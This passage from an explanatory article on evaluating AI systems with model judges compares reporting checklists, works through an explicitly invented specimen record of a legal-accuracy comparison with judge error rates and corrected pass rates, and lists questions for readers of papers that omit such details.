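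The checklists also differ on whether evidence gathered elsewhere can validate a judge. Yang and colleagues accept a judge's correlation with human judgments on a public benchmark if the benchmark covers the criterion. The multilingual review takes a stricter and safer position, objecting to using evidence from one language to validate a judge in another, as the Arabic study did with English results.

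Neither checklist includes the judge's prompt, version, settings or number of runs, so a team could complete both and readers still couldn't repeat the evaluation. Chehbouni and colleagues cover most of these details in their 45 questions, and also ask which other prompts and models the researchers tried and when they stopped adjusting them. But they don't explicitly ask for the judge's error rates on each system or for a corrected result, and a small team may find the full list too long.

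### A specimen record

A shorter record can contain what a reader needs. The study, the judge model and all the numbers below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which of two assistants gives tenants more legally accurate answers? |
| Outputs | 500 answers from each assistant, to separate random samples of questions from the same pool |
| Judge | Arbiter 3 Medium, version 2026-08-14, used on 9 November 2026; unrelated to either assistant |
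| Full prompt | "Compare the answer with the summary of the law. If any deadline, amount or right in the answer conflicts with the summary, the verdict is FAIL. Otherwise it is PASS. Ignore legal points that the summary doesn't cover. Quote the words that decided it, then give the verdict on the last line. Summary: {summary} Question: {question} Answer: {answer}" |
| Settings | Provider's default sampling, low reasoning effort, limit of 1,000 tokens, one answer per call |
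| Runs | One on all 1,000 answers; two more on 100 of them, which changed 3 verdicts |
| Unusable replies | 6, all usable after one retry |
| Prompt development | Four drafts, tried on 40 other answers; final version dated 2 November |
| Human labels | 200 random answers from each assistant. Two housing advisers labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdict or the assistant's name. A housing lawyer settled their 26 disagreements. |
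| Agreement between advisers | 93.5%, kappa 0.87 |
| Agreement between judge and final labels | 84.8% (95% interval 81% to 88%), kappa 0.68 (0.61 to 0.76) |
| Judge's errors, first assistant | Passed 13 of 78 bad answers; failed 10 of 122 good ones |
| Judge's errors, second assistant | Passed 30 of 96 bad answers; failed 8 of 104 good ones |
| Raw pass rates | First assistant 62.2%, second assistant 63.6% |
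| Corrected pass rates | First assistant 60.8% ± 5.5, second assistant 52.4% ± 6.0 (weighted prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.46 and 0.39) |
| Corrected gap | First assistant ahead by 8.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 16.5) |
| Limits | One area's housing law; no measure of tone or usefulness |

The judge's raw scores probably put the wrong assistant ahead, even though its kappa of 0.68 is "substantial" on the Landis–Koch scale and just above Caban's lowest threshold. The judge passed 31% of the second assistant's bad answers but only 17% of the first's. Readers of a paper that reported only the kappa and the raw pass rates could not have detected this. The corrected lead is uncertain because its interval barely excludes zero.

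### Reading a paper that reports none of this

Many papers name the judge, give the average scores and say little else. A reader can still ask:

- What exactly did the judge decide? Matching an answer to a reference leaves less room for error than rating its "quality". If the paper doesn't print the prompt, the reader may not be able to tell which the judge did.
- Could the judge have known the right answer, or did the researchers give it one?
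- Is the judge related to any of the systems, or did the researchers also use it to build one?
- Do the systems' outputs differ in length, tone or style in ways that could sway the judge?
- How large would the judge's errors have to be to produce the reported gap?

The last question often has a rough numerical answer. Suppose a paper reports pass rates of 68% and 61%. If the two systems are equally good and half of their answers are bad, the judge could produce that 7-point gap by wrongly passing bad answers at a rate 14 percentage points higher for one system than for the other. The specimen judge's error rates differed by about that much, so the reported gap is weak evidence. Under the same assumptions, a 30-point gap would require a 60-point difference in error rates, which is hard to believe unless the systems write very differently or the judge is very poor. No gap is safe in every case,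 since the judge's errors in Fiedler's biology test shifted the comparison by 17.5 points.

A large gap on a narrow criterion, scored by a capable and unrelated judge, is reasonable evidence of which system is better. Close rankings and exact rates are much less reliable, and readers shouldn't compare them with figures from a paper that used another judge. Examples printed in the paper are evidence on their own. A transcript in which a model gives dangerous instructions shows that the model can do so, even if the judge's count of such cases is wrong.

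If the researchers released the outputs, the reader can also check the judge. Labelling 50 outputs from each of two systems takes about five hours at three minutes per output, and that sample is large enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong about either system.
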